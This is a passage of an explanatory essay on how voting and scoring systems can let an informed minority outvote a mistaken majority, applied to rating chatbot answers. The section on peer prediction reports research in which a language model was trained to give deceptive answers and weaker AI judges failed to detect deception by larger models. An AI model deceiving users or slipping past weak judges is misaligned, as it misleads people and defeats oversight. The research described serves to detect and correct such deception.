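This benefit probably doesn't carry over to helpfulness votes. A yes-or-no vote can't be ten times too high, so there are no extreme values for discussion to correct. Voters can still learn from one another's reasons, but a displayed tally doesn't show those reasons.

### When displayed scores make no difference

A more recent experiment found no sign that people follow displayed scores. In *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow Posts*, Figl, Kirchner and colleagues (2025) built an imitation of Stack Overflow with three programming questions and three answers to each. They put the answers in random order and asked 91 people to rate each one's helpfulness from 1 to 7. One randomly assigned group saw scores of 10, 3 and 0 beside the answers, always in that order from top to bottom, and the other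 group saw no scores.

Neither position nor the presence of scores had a significant effect. If people had followed the scores, ratings would have fallen more steeply down the page in the group that saw them, but the slopes differed by only 0.03 points per place (p = 0.79). But with so few participants, the scores could have widened the gap between the top and bottom answers by about half a point without the test detecting it.

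Explanations within the code mattered much more. Experienced programmers rated code with explanatory notes on separate lines 5.48 on average, compared with 4.39 for code without notes. Novices' averages were 5.60 and 4.07. Clear notes may therefore help a correct minority answer, but a wrong answer can have clear notes too.

The participants had only three short answers to compare and were told to read them all. A visitor to a busy page may use the scores to decide what to read. Figl and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Van Der Linden and colleagues in which scores and similar details did influence which code people chose. In the 2025 experiment, all the answers worked and produced similar results, so it can't show whether a high score makes people more likely to accept a wrong answer.

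### What it costs to hide the score

The simplest response to herding is to hide the tally until a reader has voted. In 2013 Reddit began letting moderators hide comment scores for a set time after posting, to reduce bandwagon voting. *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment*, by the LessWrong user TurnTrout, proposes hiding both of that site's scores for the first hour or moving them below the text.

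A member of LessWrong's team replied that he reads perhaps 10% of what he scrolls past and needs the scores to choose. The site could still sort comments by a hidden score, but readers couldn't tell a comment at +2 from one at +35. He also uses the scores to find contributions that were unfairly downvoted early on and votes them back up so that people will see them, which he couldn't do if the scores were hidden. TurnTrout came to favour a compromise, with the quality score above the comment and the agreement score below it.

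Sites could settle part of this argument by hiding the tally from a random group of readers. If the group that sees the tally gives popular answers higher ratios and unpopular answers lower ones, the display is affecting the votes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 65% helpful, a site would need about 1,500 votes in each group, which smaller sites may struggle to collect. The LessWrong team member said he had spent hundreds of hours on such comparisons and learned almost nothing useful from them.

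The only evidence of herding on LessWrong itself comes from Gwern's *LW anchoring experiment*, an informal test in which he planted random votes and comments on articles. The estimated effect was fairly large, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

### Votes that correct the order

Where a text appears also affects how people vote on it. In *Was this review helpful to you?*, Sipos, Ghosh and Joachims found that Amazon reviews received more votes when they were ranked too high or too low. The votes were more positive when a review was ranked too low and more negative when it was ranked too high. Some people apparently vote "helpful" to say that a review should be ranked higher.

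This tendency works against herding, but it makes helpfulness ratios harder to compare. Suppose two reviews deserve second place. One starts there and gets a ratio of 0.70. The other starts in eighth place, where 36 of its first 40 voters try to move it up by calling it helpful. After it reaches second place, 28 of the next 40 voters call it helpful. Its overall ratio is 64/80, or 0.80, although the two reviews are equally good.

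The LessWrong team member votes in a similar way, often removing a strong upvote once other people have raised the comment's score. His final vote is then a poor measure of how good he thinks the comment is.

Corrections like these help an accurate answer only if voters recognise that it should rank higher. Most readers of the nosebleed page would think the advice to lean forward belonged at the bottom. If an expert moved it to the top, they would have more reason to vote against it.

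Randomizing the order lets a site measure these effects. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) uses data from a period when a question-and-answer site randomly ordered answers with equal scores. In an experiment from the same paper, answers' popularity, averaged over their positions, was fairly consistent between separate trials, with a correlation of 0.67 when people could see two answers and 0.80 when they could see eight. Votes therefore contain some stable information about the answers themselves, but a shared misconception could also produce consistent votes.

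### Removing the effects of rank and earlier votes

A site that can't randomise the order can try to correct for its effect on votes afterwards. *Beyond Exchangeability* (Lee, Jin and Mimno, 2016) presents a statistical model for doing this, the Chinese Voting Process. It is named after the Chinese restaurant process, a standard model in which popular options attract more people.

The model divides each vote into two steps. First, a reader chooses which answer to judge. The chance of choosing the answer at rank *k* is proportional to

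(1 / (1 + *k*))^τ,

where τ measures how strongly readers favour the top of the page. If τ is 1, the first answer is five times as likely to receive the next vote as the ninth.

The reader then votes for or against the chosen answer. The model predicts the log-odds of a positive vote, meaning the logarithm of the chance of a positive vote divided by the chance of a negative one, as

*q* + λ*r* + μ*s* + ν*u*.

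Here *r* and *s* are the positive and negative shares of the answer's earlier votes, and *u* is its length relative to the other answers. The weights λ, μ and ν measure how much each of these matters, and *q* is the answer's estimated quality. A program finds the values that best predict each vote from the situation when it was cast, with a penalty for extreme values.

For example, suppose that λ is 2 and that μ and ν are zero. Answer A has 80% positive votes so far, and 70% of the next voters approve of it. Answer B has 20% positive votes so far, and 60% of the next voters approve of it. A's log-odds of approval are 0.85, of which its earlier votes account for 1.6, so its quality is −0.75. B's log-odds are 0.41, of which its earlier votes account for 0.4, so its quality is about zero. The model predicts that 56% of voters would approve of A and 73% of B if both had started with evenly divided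 votes.

The order of the votes therefore affects the estimate. An answer with three upvotes followed by three downvotes gets a lower estimate than one with three downvotes followed by three upvotes, because in each case the later voters went against the visible majority.

Lee and colleagues fitted the model to reviews of 363 Amazon products and answers on 82 forums in the Stack Exchange network, which includes Stack Overflow. The model predicted people's first 50 votes better than simpler versions did. On average, its quality estimates also matched the tone of the comments under each answer more closely than the display order did, leaving about half as much error.

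This isn't a test of accuracy, though, because commenters and voters come from the same crowd. Where most readers share a misconception, the model will rate the correct answer as low quality, and the comments beneath it will probably be hostile too.

Of all the communities, Amazon's users were the most influenced by rank but the least inclined to follow a review's earlier votes. This is consistent with the penalty for unusual star ratings, because someone can ignore the votes on a review and still dislike it for disagreeing with the average rating.

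The correction also requires the full voting history, including each answer's rank and tally at the time of each vote. A site that saves only the final totals can't apply it later.

### Sources, reasons and time to check

These changes to the display can make votes more independent, but they don't give voters new information about the subject. When most people are wrong, a site also needs to give them a way to find out that they are wrong.

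Checking takes time, so the same effort produces fewer votes. At the news raters' speed of 36 seconds per article, 101 votes take about an hour, and so do 13 votes at four and a half minutes each. Suppose a quick voter has a 40% chance of being right about a common misconception, and checking raises that chance to 60%. A majority of the 101 quick voters is right about 2% of the time, while a majority of the 13 careful ones is right 77% of the time. On an easier question, where voters are right 70% of the time without checking, having 13 voters instead of 101 lowers the majority's accuracy only from nearly 100% to 94%.

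But if checking raises the 40% only to 45%, the majority will still usually be wrong. The experiment by Resnick and colleagues, in which people searched for evidence before judging news, is a good reason to expect some benefit, but it doesn't show how large the benefit would be for AI answers, or for mistakes that search results repeat.

Showing a source is easier, but it helps only if voters open it. A site could test whether they do by attaching irrelevant links to some practice answers. If those links raise votes as much as relevant ones do, voters aren't using the sources to check the answers.

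Requiring voters to give a reason can make a negative vote easier to interpret. Yu and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which people's reasons for finding a review unhelpful included too little information, poor writing and low credibility. Only low credibility suggests that a review might be false. Having voters choose from a list of reasons could also discourage careless votes. On the restaurant site that Yu and colleagues studied, people who voted "not helpful" wrote fewer and shorter reviews than people who voted "helpful".

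Requiring voters to give a reason could leave too few of them. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* estimates that only 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on what they view. The extra work may also leave mainly the people with the strongest opinions, so a site that requires a reason should track changes in the mix of voters as well as their number.

### A vote on factual AI answers

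The specification below is for a company that wants to know whether its chatbot's factual answers are correct. Each vote takes a minute or more, so the company would collect these votes on a sample of answers and keep the ordinary thumbs buttons for complaints about tone or length.

| Part | What the voter sees or does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One claim that can be checked, such as "Lean forward during a nosebleed" | Inference from LessWrong users' trouble voting on several claims at once |
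| Accuracy | "Is this claim correct?", with the choices yes, no and can't tell | Crowds did well with similar questions about news, but the wording is untested against "helpful" |
| Usefulness | A separate question afterwards: "Did the answer give you what you needed?" | Favourable reports from two forums, with no controlled test |
| Earlier votes | Hidden until the voter has answered | Randomised experiments found herding, though Figl and colleagues found no effect of scores |
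| Order | Random, if there are several answers | Amazon votes depended on rank; position had no significant effect with three short answers |
| Source | A link, which a random half of voters must open before they answer | Searching improved judgments of news; untested for AI answers |
| Reason | After a "no": false, out of date or unsupported | Inference |
| Records | None; the company saves the time, the version of the answer, its position and any visible tally | Needed for the correction by Lee and colleagues |

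Suppose 400 people vote on the claim about leaning forward, and nobody chooses "can't tell". Of the 200 who vote without having to open the source, 60 (30%) say the claim is correct. Of the 200 who must open it first, 110 (55%) say the claim is correct. Overall, 42.5% of voters call the claim correct, so a simple majority would reject it. But having to open the source raised support for the claim by 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about nine points. The company should send a claim like this to an expert before training the chatbot to say the opposite.

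The increase shows that the source persuaded people, but a convincing and mistaken web page could do the same for tilting the head back. So the company needs to include claims it already knows to be true or false, including some common misconceptions. If opening the sources moves voters towards the truth on those claims, a similar shift on a claim whose truth is unknown is a reason to take the minority seriously. If it moves them towards the misconceptions about as often, the company should choose better sources before collecting more votes.

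## Counting votes so that an informed minority can win

After a site improves the question it asks, its display and its sources, most voters can still be wrong. Whether the correct answer can then win depends on how the site counts votes and on what it rewards, because rewards can change how people vote.

### Rewards for matching the majority

Suppose a site pays people a dollar whenever their answer matches another voter's, chosen at random. A nurse knows that people with nosebleeds should lean forward, but she expects 70% of the other voters to recommend tilting the head back. She would earn 70 cents on average by giving the wrong answer and 30 cents by giving the right one. If the site paid only for matching the majority, honesty would cost her even more, because the majority of 101 voters drawn from this group would almost certainly be wrong.

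Payments like these deter random clicking, and they do no harm when voters expect most people to agree with them. But they penalize anyone who knows something most others don't. The contributor scores on Community Notes can have the same effect, except that contributors lose status rather than money.

Recruiting more voters wouldn't solve the problem. Alimohammadi and colleagues proved that if contributors shift their ratings towards the verdict they expect, X's formula misestimates the helpfulness of at least some notes, however many notes and raters it has.

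### The surprisingly popular rule

People who know an uncommon fact often realise that it is uncommon. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) built a counting rule on this observation in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. Each voter gives an answer and predicts what percentage of other voters will give each answer. The site averages these predictions, then chooses the answer that got a larger share of the votes than predicted.

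Their main example is the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" The capital is Harrisburg, but most people say yes, probably because Philadelphia is a large and famous city. Suppose 60% say yes. If Philadelphia were the capital, more people would say yes, perhaps 90%. Voters know both percentages, but they don't know which situation they are in.

Suppose also that voters consider the two situations equally likely before they consult their own memory. Someone who then remembers Philadelphia as the capital puts the chance that it is the capital at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. He predicts that 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60%, or 78%, of people will say yes. Someone who remembers a different capital puts the chance that it is Philadelphia at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4), or 20%, and predicts that 66% will say yes.

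The average prediction for "yes" is 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 66%, or about 73%. Only 60% vote "yes", so "no" gets 40% of the votes against a predicted 27%, and the rule chooses "no". If Philadelphia were the capital, the average prediction would be about 77% and 90% would vote "yes", so the rule would choose "yes". The rule works in both situations because all the predictions fall between 60% and 90%, while the actual "yes" share is either 60% or 90%.

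The rule therefore works only if an answer is more popular when it is true than when it is false, and if voters have a rough idea of how popular it would be in each case.

Weighting votes by confidence would not have helped, since the people who said yes about Philadelphia were roughly as confident as those who said no. Prelec and colleagues also proved that no rule based only on votes and confidence can always find the right answer, even when voters are perfectly rational. They constructed two questions on which two-thirds of people say yes with 67% confidence and the rest say no with 83% confidence, so only voters' predictions of how others will vote distinguish the questions. On average, voters predict 81% yes votes on the question whose right answer is no and 42% on the one whose right answer is yes.

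### Tests on capitals, skin lesions and paintings

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items. Three groups answered questions about the 50 state capitals, and another group answered 80 general-knowledge questions. Dermatologists judged whether 80 skin lesions were malignant, and art professionals and laypeople estimated the prices of 90 artworks.

The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 items for which the researchers also measured confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than majority voting and 24.2% fewer than confidence-weighted voting.

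The rule reduced errors by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. On most of the general-knowledge questions, people predicted a nearly even split, which gave the rule few chances to overturn a majority. The capital questions all had the same form as the Philadelphia one, and that form invites a common mistake, so the rule would probably reduce errors by less than 48% on a site's ordinary questions.

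The art results show how the surprisingly popular rule can help an informed minority. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but the majority of professionals priced it that high only 10% of the time. Expensive works are rare, so people who don't recognise one sensibly guess low, and a majority vote counts that same guess once for every voter who makes it. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

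Repeating these tests will require many questions. In simulations with 50 questions and 30 voters, the rule's advantage over majority voting was statistically significant only 40% of the time.

### When the rule fails

Suppose 30% of voters know to lean forward during a nosebleed, and they expect only 20% of people to agree with them. The others expect 10% to choose leaning forward. The predicted share for leaning forward is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 10%, or 13%. Its actual share is 30%, so it wins. But the informed voters may assume that everyone learned the same first aid as they did. If they expect 90% to agree with them, the predicted share rises to 34%, which is more than the actual 30%, and tilting the head back wins.

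The rule can also overturn a correct majority. If 90% of voters correctly chose leaning forward and everyone predicted that 95% would, tilting back would win because it got 10% of the votes against a predicted 5%. A small group with a false belief can win whenever other people underestimate its size.

The rule can choose an answer because of a difference small enough to arise by chance. Lee, Danileiko and Vi give an example from American football in *Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games"*. Only 22% of voters thought the Cleveland Browns would beat the Pittsburgh Steelers, but the average prediction of that share was 20%, so the rule chose the Browns. The Steelers won. With 100 voters, the margin of error on the 22% would be about eight points, four times the difference that led the rule to choose the Browns.

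Over a whole season, the rule got 170 of 256 games right when it used the votes of people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable. A majority vote of the same people did slightly better. The researchers first reported 174, which put the rule slightly ahead, but that count came from a coding error.

Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, ran three more tests on future events. The table shows how often each way of counting was right:

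| Events and voters | Majority vote | Weighted by confidence | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games, students | 53.9% | 55.6% | 51.4% |
| Same games, top fifth on a football quiz | 59.0% | 59.7% | 60.2% |
| 110 US election races, online workers | 79.1% | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| Same races, self-described experts | 77.3% | 76.4% | 71.8% |
| Same races, perfect scores on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 80.0% | 82.7% |
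| 465 basketball games, fans and students | 65.9% | 65.5% | 67.3% |

The rule did best among people who had shown that they knew the subject, and worst among those who only said they did. Its leads were small (2.5 football games, 3.5 elections and 6.5 basketball games) and could be luck. FiveThirtyEight, a website that forecasts with statistical models, beat the rule in every comparison.

Sport and elections are hard tests because nobody knows the result in advance, whereas some people do know the capital of Pennsylvania. A site that wants to use the rule on factual answers can learn more from the state capital results than from the football results, if some of its voters know the facts.

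### Rankings and AI judges

The surprisingly popular rule can also help a crowd rank things. For *SP-Rank*, Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2026) collected 12,384 responses from 1,152 people, who ranked countries by population, films by earnings and paintings by auction price. In most versions of the task, people also predicted how others would answer. The researchers compared the combined rankings with the true order, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship.

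When people ranked four items and predicted the most common ranking, adding the predictions raised the correlation from 0.13 to 0.54 with one standard counting method and from 0.40 to 0.62 with another. In one version with five items, the correlation rose from 0.08 to 0.85. That comparison is less fair because people voted only for their top three but predicted a full ranking, so the predictions supplied an order that the votes lacked.

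The results are different when the voters are AI models. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) calculated how often each pair of models agreed across many questions, rather than asking the models to predict one another's answers, and used those rates to work out how many votes each answer should get. In a simulation with four models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, a majority vote on two-option questions was right 85.1% of the time and the surprisingly popular rule 79.9%.

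One of their examples shows why. Two models are always right and two guess at random. Sometimes both guessers choose the wrong answer, which leaves a two-two tie. Because the two good models always agree with each other, the calculation gives an expected count of about 2.3 votes for the correct answer. The correct answer gets only two, so the wrong answer wins under the rule.

Ai and colleagues therefore reversed part of the calculation, working out the expected number of votes for each answer if the models had answered differently. This inverse rule was right 90.5% of the time in the simulation. A rule designed for people with shared misconceptions may not improve a panel of AI judges.

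### The Bayesian truth serum

The surprisingly popular rule is easy to manipulate. Suppose 80% of voters give the correct answer and predict that 22% of people will choose the wrong one. The other 20% are an organised group that votes for the wrong answer. If its members honestly predict 30% support for that answer, the average prediction is about 24%, which is above the actual 20%, so the wrong answer loses. If they claim to expect 1%, the average falls to about 18%, and the wrong answer wins.

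One defence is to score the predictions as well as the answers. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, had already proposed a score that does this. Each voter gives an answer and a prediction, as before. If a share *x* of voters choose an answer and their average prediction for it is *y*, everyone who chose that answer earns

ln(*x*/*y*).

Here *y* is the geometric mean of the predictions, found by averaging their logarithms and exponentiating the result. Voters also lose points for inaccurate predictions. For each possible answer, the site multiplies the answer's actual share by ln(predicted share/actual share), then adds the results. The sum is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

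In the nosebleed example, leaning forward gets 30% of the votes. The informed voters predicted 20% and the others 10%, for a geometric mean of 12.3%. Choosing leaning forward earns ln(0.30/0.123), or 0.89 points, while choosing tilting back loses 0.22 points. After the deductions for inaccurate predictions, the informed voters have 0.86 points each and the others have −0.37. If voters were rewarded for matching the majority instead, the informed voters would have done worse.

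Honest answers score well because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. In the Philadelphia example, someone who believes the answer is yes expects 78% of people to say yes and the average prediction to be about 75%. Someone who believes the answer is no expects 34% to say no and the average prediction to be about 26%. Both expect their own answer to be more common than people predict. Prelec showed that if everyone else is honest, an honest answer earns the highest expected score, even for voters who think they are in the minority.

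The proof assumes a large crowd whose members start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed and interpret their own opinion in the same way. Real voters may not meet these conditions. Few will work out the logarithms, so most will have to trust the site's claim that answering honestly is in their interest.

The score also doesn't remove every reason to lie. A member of the organised group who predicted 1% when the actual share was 20% would lose 0.43 points, but someone who cares more about the result than the payment may accept the loss. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) develops a related voting method for people who vote strategically.

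### Peer prediction

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed peer prediction, in which a site uses one person's answer to predict someone else's and pays the first person for the accuracy of that prediction. Voters don't have to make predictions themselves, but the site must already know how people's answers are related.

For the Philadelphia question, suppose the site knows that when one voter says yes, another says yes 78% of the time, and when one says no, another says yes 66% of the time. The site uses the figure that matches the first voter's answer to predict the answer of a second voter chosen at random. It then pays the first voter two dollars plus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the second voter's actual answer.

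A voter who believes the answer is no expects the second voter to say yes 66% of the time. Her expected payment is $1.36 if she honestly says no and $1.32 if she says yes to fit in. She earns slightly more by dissenting, even though she expects most people to disagree with her, because her honest answer helps the site predict the second vote more accurately.

But everyone saying yes regardless of what they believe is also a stable outcome. Each voter then receives $1.75 for a correct prediction made with 78% confidence. A lone voter who says no receives only $1.58, so nobody has a reason to start being honest. Everyone also earns more than honest voters would, without having to think about the question.

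Researchers have developed multi-task versions to deal with this problem. In a simple version, a voter earns a point if she agrees with a second voter on the same question. She loses a point if her answer to another question agrees with his answer to a third. If everyone always says yes, the gains and losses cancel out. If voters answer honestly and are right 80% of the time, and half the correct answers are yes, they agree on the same question 68% of the time and across different questions 50% of the time, for an average gain of 0.18 points.

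Voters can still do better by coordinating on something irrelevant. Suppose everyone chooses the longer answer in each pair, and the longer answer appears first half the time. Their votes always match on the same pair but match only half the time across different pairs, so they earn 0.5 points each.

The method also rewards the nurse for giving the wrong answer. She earns the same-question point 70% of the time if she recommends tilting back, but only 30% of the time if she tells the truth. The deduction doesn't change this, because it comes from her answers to other questions. Multi-task payments discourage people from giving the same report every time, but a voter who knows that her peers share a misconception still earns more by repeating it.

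### Training AI models with peer prediction

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to judge answers from AI models. Several models answer the same question, and a separate model, which can be much weaker, estimates how likely each answer is. An answer's score depends on how much it helps the weak model predict the other answers:

ln(probability of another answer after seeing this one) − ln(probability before).

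If the weak model gives another answer a 20% chance at first and a 50% chance after reading the answer under test, the tested answer earns ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92 points. The researchers repeat this for each pair of answers. They reason that someone who understands a problem can often guess which mistakes others will make, whereas a misleading answer gives little help in predicting other answers.

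To test the method, researchers trained an AI model with eight billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then trained it again to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The weak model had only 135 million parameters, and the scores didn't use the correct answers to any of the 37,079 questions. The second round of training recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost. It worked better than having a model with seven billion parameters judge the answers directly.

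Qiu and colleagues also found that AI judges did worse than random guessing at detecting deception by models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

These results are promising for detecting dishonest answers, but they provide less evidence about correct minority answers. In the training experiment, the researchers compared answers from four models, only one of which had instructions to deceive, so the honest answers came from the majority. If three of four models honestly recommended tilting the head back, each of their answers might help predict the other two and earn a high score. The proofs cover models that deceive independently, but the researchers leave collusion largely to future research.

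### Weighting voters by gold questions

A gold question is one whose answer the site already knows. By mixing some in with the others, a site can measure how often each voter is right. It can then give more weight to reliable voters. For a question with two possible answers, a voter who is right with probability *p* should get the weight

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

A voter who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, and one who guesses at random has a weight of zero. If two 90% voters choose leaning forward and five 60% voters choose tilting back, leaning forward wins 4.39 to 2.03.

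The formula comes from comparing how likely these votes are under each answer. If leaning forward is correct, the two good voters were right and the other five were wrong, and the probability of that is proportional to 0.9² × 0.4⁵. If tilting back is correct, the probability is proportional to 0.1² × 0.6⁵. The first figure is 10.7 times the second, so if the answers seemed equally likely before the vote, leaning forward now has a 91% chance of being right. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum of weights.

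Ai and colleagues proved that no other way of counting is more accurate on average if voters err independently and their true accuracies are known. With *K* possible answers, the weight becomes ln((*K* − 1)*p*/(1 − *p*)).

In practice, a site has to estimate each person's accuracy, and a short test gives a poor estimate. Someone who gets 18 of 20 gold questions right might have a true accuracy anywhere from 68% to 99%, and so a weight anywhere from 0.8 to 4.4. Someone who gets all 20 right would have an infinite weight. Adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to everyone's record reduces the perfect scorer's weight to 3.04.

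The gold questions should also cover known misconceptions. If they test only first aid that most people know, the nurse and the people who believe in tilting back will have similar scores and so similar weights. The site should replace the questions regularly, because voters can share the answers or learn to recognise the questions and take care only with those.

Even good weights often fail to recover a correct answer that few voters know. Ai and colleagues estimated the accuracy of four AI models from their patterns of agreement, without gold questions, and weighted their votes by these estimates. This raised accuracy from 89.3% to 90.4% on a standard set of exam questions, but only from 17.2% to 24.8% on the questions where at least two models had chosen the same wrong answer.

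A site without gold questions may be able to identify knowledgeable voters by how far they expect their answers to differ from the crowd's. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, asked people how likely a statement was to be true and what the average answer would be, then weighted each person by the difference between the two figures.

For example, suppose three nurses think there is a 95% chance that leaning forward is right, and expect the average estimate to be 30%. Seven other people think the chance is 10% and expect an average of 15%. Each nurse gets a weight of 0.65 and each of the others gets 0.05, so the weighted average is 82%, compared with a simple average of 36%.

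Martinie and colleagues tested this with 459 people and 500 school-science statements. On a 100-point accuracy scale, the weighted forecasts scored 6.2 points higher than simple averages given the same adjustment for excessive caution. But the method also gives a large weight to a confident crank who knows that nobody agrees with him, so it would be risky on subjects that attract many cranks.

### Weighting Community Notes contributors by consistency

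Community Notes has years of ratings but few known answers. To weight its contributors by consistency instead of agreement, Alimohammadi and colleagues use four steps:

1. Fit X's usual formula and use it to predict each rating.
2. Subtract each prediction from the actual rating. The difference is called the residual.
3. Square each contributor's residuals and average them to get their variance.
4. Fit the formula again, giving each contributor a weight of 1 divided by their variance.

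A contributor whose ratings typically differ from the prediction by 0.2 has a variance of 0.04 and a weight of 25, while one whose ratings typically differ by 0.4 has a variance of 0.16 and a weight of 6.25. Someone who regularly sides with a political minority can keep a high weight because the formula accounts for her viewpoint.

The researchers tested the method on ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, using each week's estimates to predict the next week's ratings. The method's mean error was 5.7% lower than the unweighted formula's, and its median error was 28.0% lower. The weighting apparently improved ordinary predictions much more than it reduced the largest errors.

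Better predictions could help X decide on notes sooner, but they don't show that it would choose more accurate ones. A partisan who marks down every note from the other side is very predictable and could gain influence.

The method may also do little for someone with specialist knowledge. Suppose the nurse rates 20 first-aid notes correctly while the crowd gets eight of them wrong. If her ratings are 0.2 from the prediction on 12 notes and 0.7 on the other eight, her variance is 0.22 and her weight is 4.5, less than a fifth of the weight given to a contributor whose ratings are always 0.2 from the prediction. The formula can account for steady political disagreement, but it treats the nurse's correct disagreement with the crowd as noise.

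Alimohammadi and colleagues proved that their weights give the most precise estimates of helpfulness of any weights of this kind when contributors report their real opinions. They leave open whether the new rule would make contributors more honest. It removes the direct reward for matching the verdict, but contributors who learned how it worked could try to make their ratings more predictable.

### Experts and later outcomes

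When the counting rules disagree, a site can ask an expert. In the earlier audit of 1,000 questions, a large majority vote was right on 800. Suppose the surprisingly popular rule disagrees with the majority on 180 of the 1,000 questions and is right on 140 of those 180. Letting it overrule the majority would raise accuracy from 80% to 90%. If experts who are right 95% of the time decided those 180 questions instead, accuracy would be about 93%, and the site would need experts for only 18% of the questions.

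This works only where expertise makes people more accurate. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) reports a test in which experts sorted research pitches into four quality grades. Their agreement was 0.047 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Their majority verdict was correct on 41.6% of the 89 pitches that didn't end in a tie. After the researchers removed some participants, the experts scored 39.7% and a panel of junior researchers scored 40.8%.

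Judging research ideas is much harder than checking advice about nosebleeds, but even the professional fact-checkers in the study by Allen and colleagues were unanimous on only about half of the articles. A site should therefore have at least two experts judge a sample of questions separately. If they rarely agree, sending each contested answer to an expert will mostly replace the crowd's opinion with one person's.

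Events eventually settle some questions, so a site can pay people for accuracy. It could ask programmers how likely researchers are to find a security flaw in a piece of code within a year, then pay each programmer a dollar minus the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if they find one, 0 if not). A programmer who thinks the chance is 95% expects to earn 95 cents by saying so, but only 53 cents if she says 30% to match everyone else. Other people's forecasts don't affect her payment, so she has no reason to follow them.

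*Collective Revelation* points out that payments of this kind depend on someone observing the outcome. That may take years, and many questions never have an outcome to observe. The outcome must also be independent of the votes. A note's final status on Community Notes doesn't qualify, because contributors' ratings determine it.

The table compares the methods. The truth serum and peer prediction are ways of paying voters, so a site that uses either still has to choose how to count the answers.

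| Method | Data needed | Can a correct minority win? | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote with rewards for matching | Answers | No, and honest dissent costs money or status | Deters random clicking but rewards copying |
| Surprisingly popular rule | Answers and predictions of others' answers | Yes, if informed voters know they are in the minority | Weak, because a group can submit false predictions |
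| Bayesian truth serum | Answers and predictions from a large crowd | Depends on the counting rule, but honest dissent can pay | Better, because false predictions cost points |
| Peer prediction | Answers, plus either known links between them or many shared questions | Depends on the counting rule, and a voter who knows her peers are wrong may still earn more by agreeing | Weak against voters who coordinate |
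| Gold-question weights | Each voter's results on questions with known answers | Yes, if the gold questions test the relevant knowledge | Good while the gold questions stay secret |
| Residual-stability weights | A long rating history for each voter | Sometimes, but specialist knowledge can look like noise | Untested; predictable partisans may gain weight |
| Expert review | Experts' time and a rule for choosing questions | Yes, if the experts are reliable on the subject | Good, if voters can't choose the experts |
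| Later outcomes | An outcome that someone can observe | Yes, once the outcome is known | Strong, if voters can't influence the outcome |
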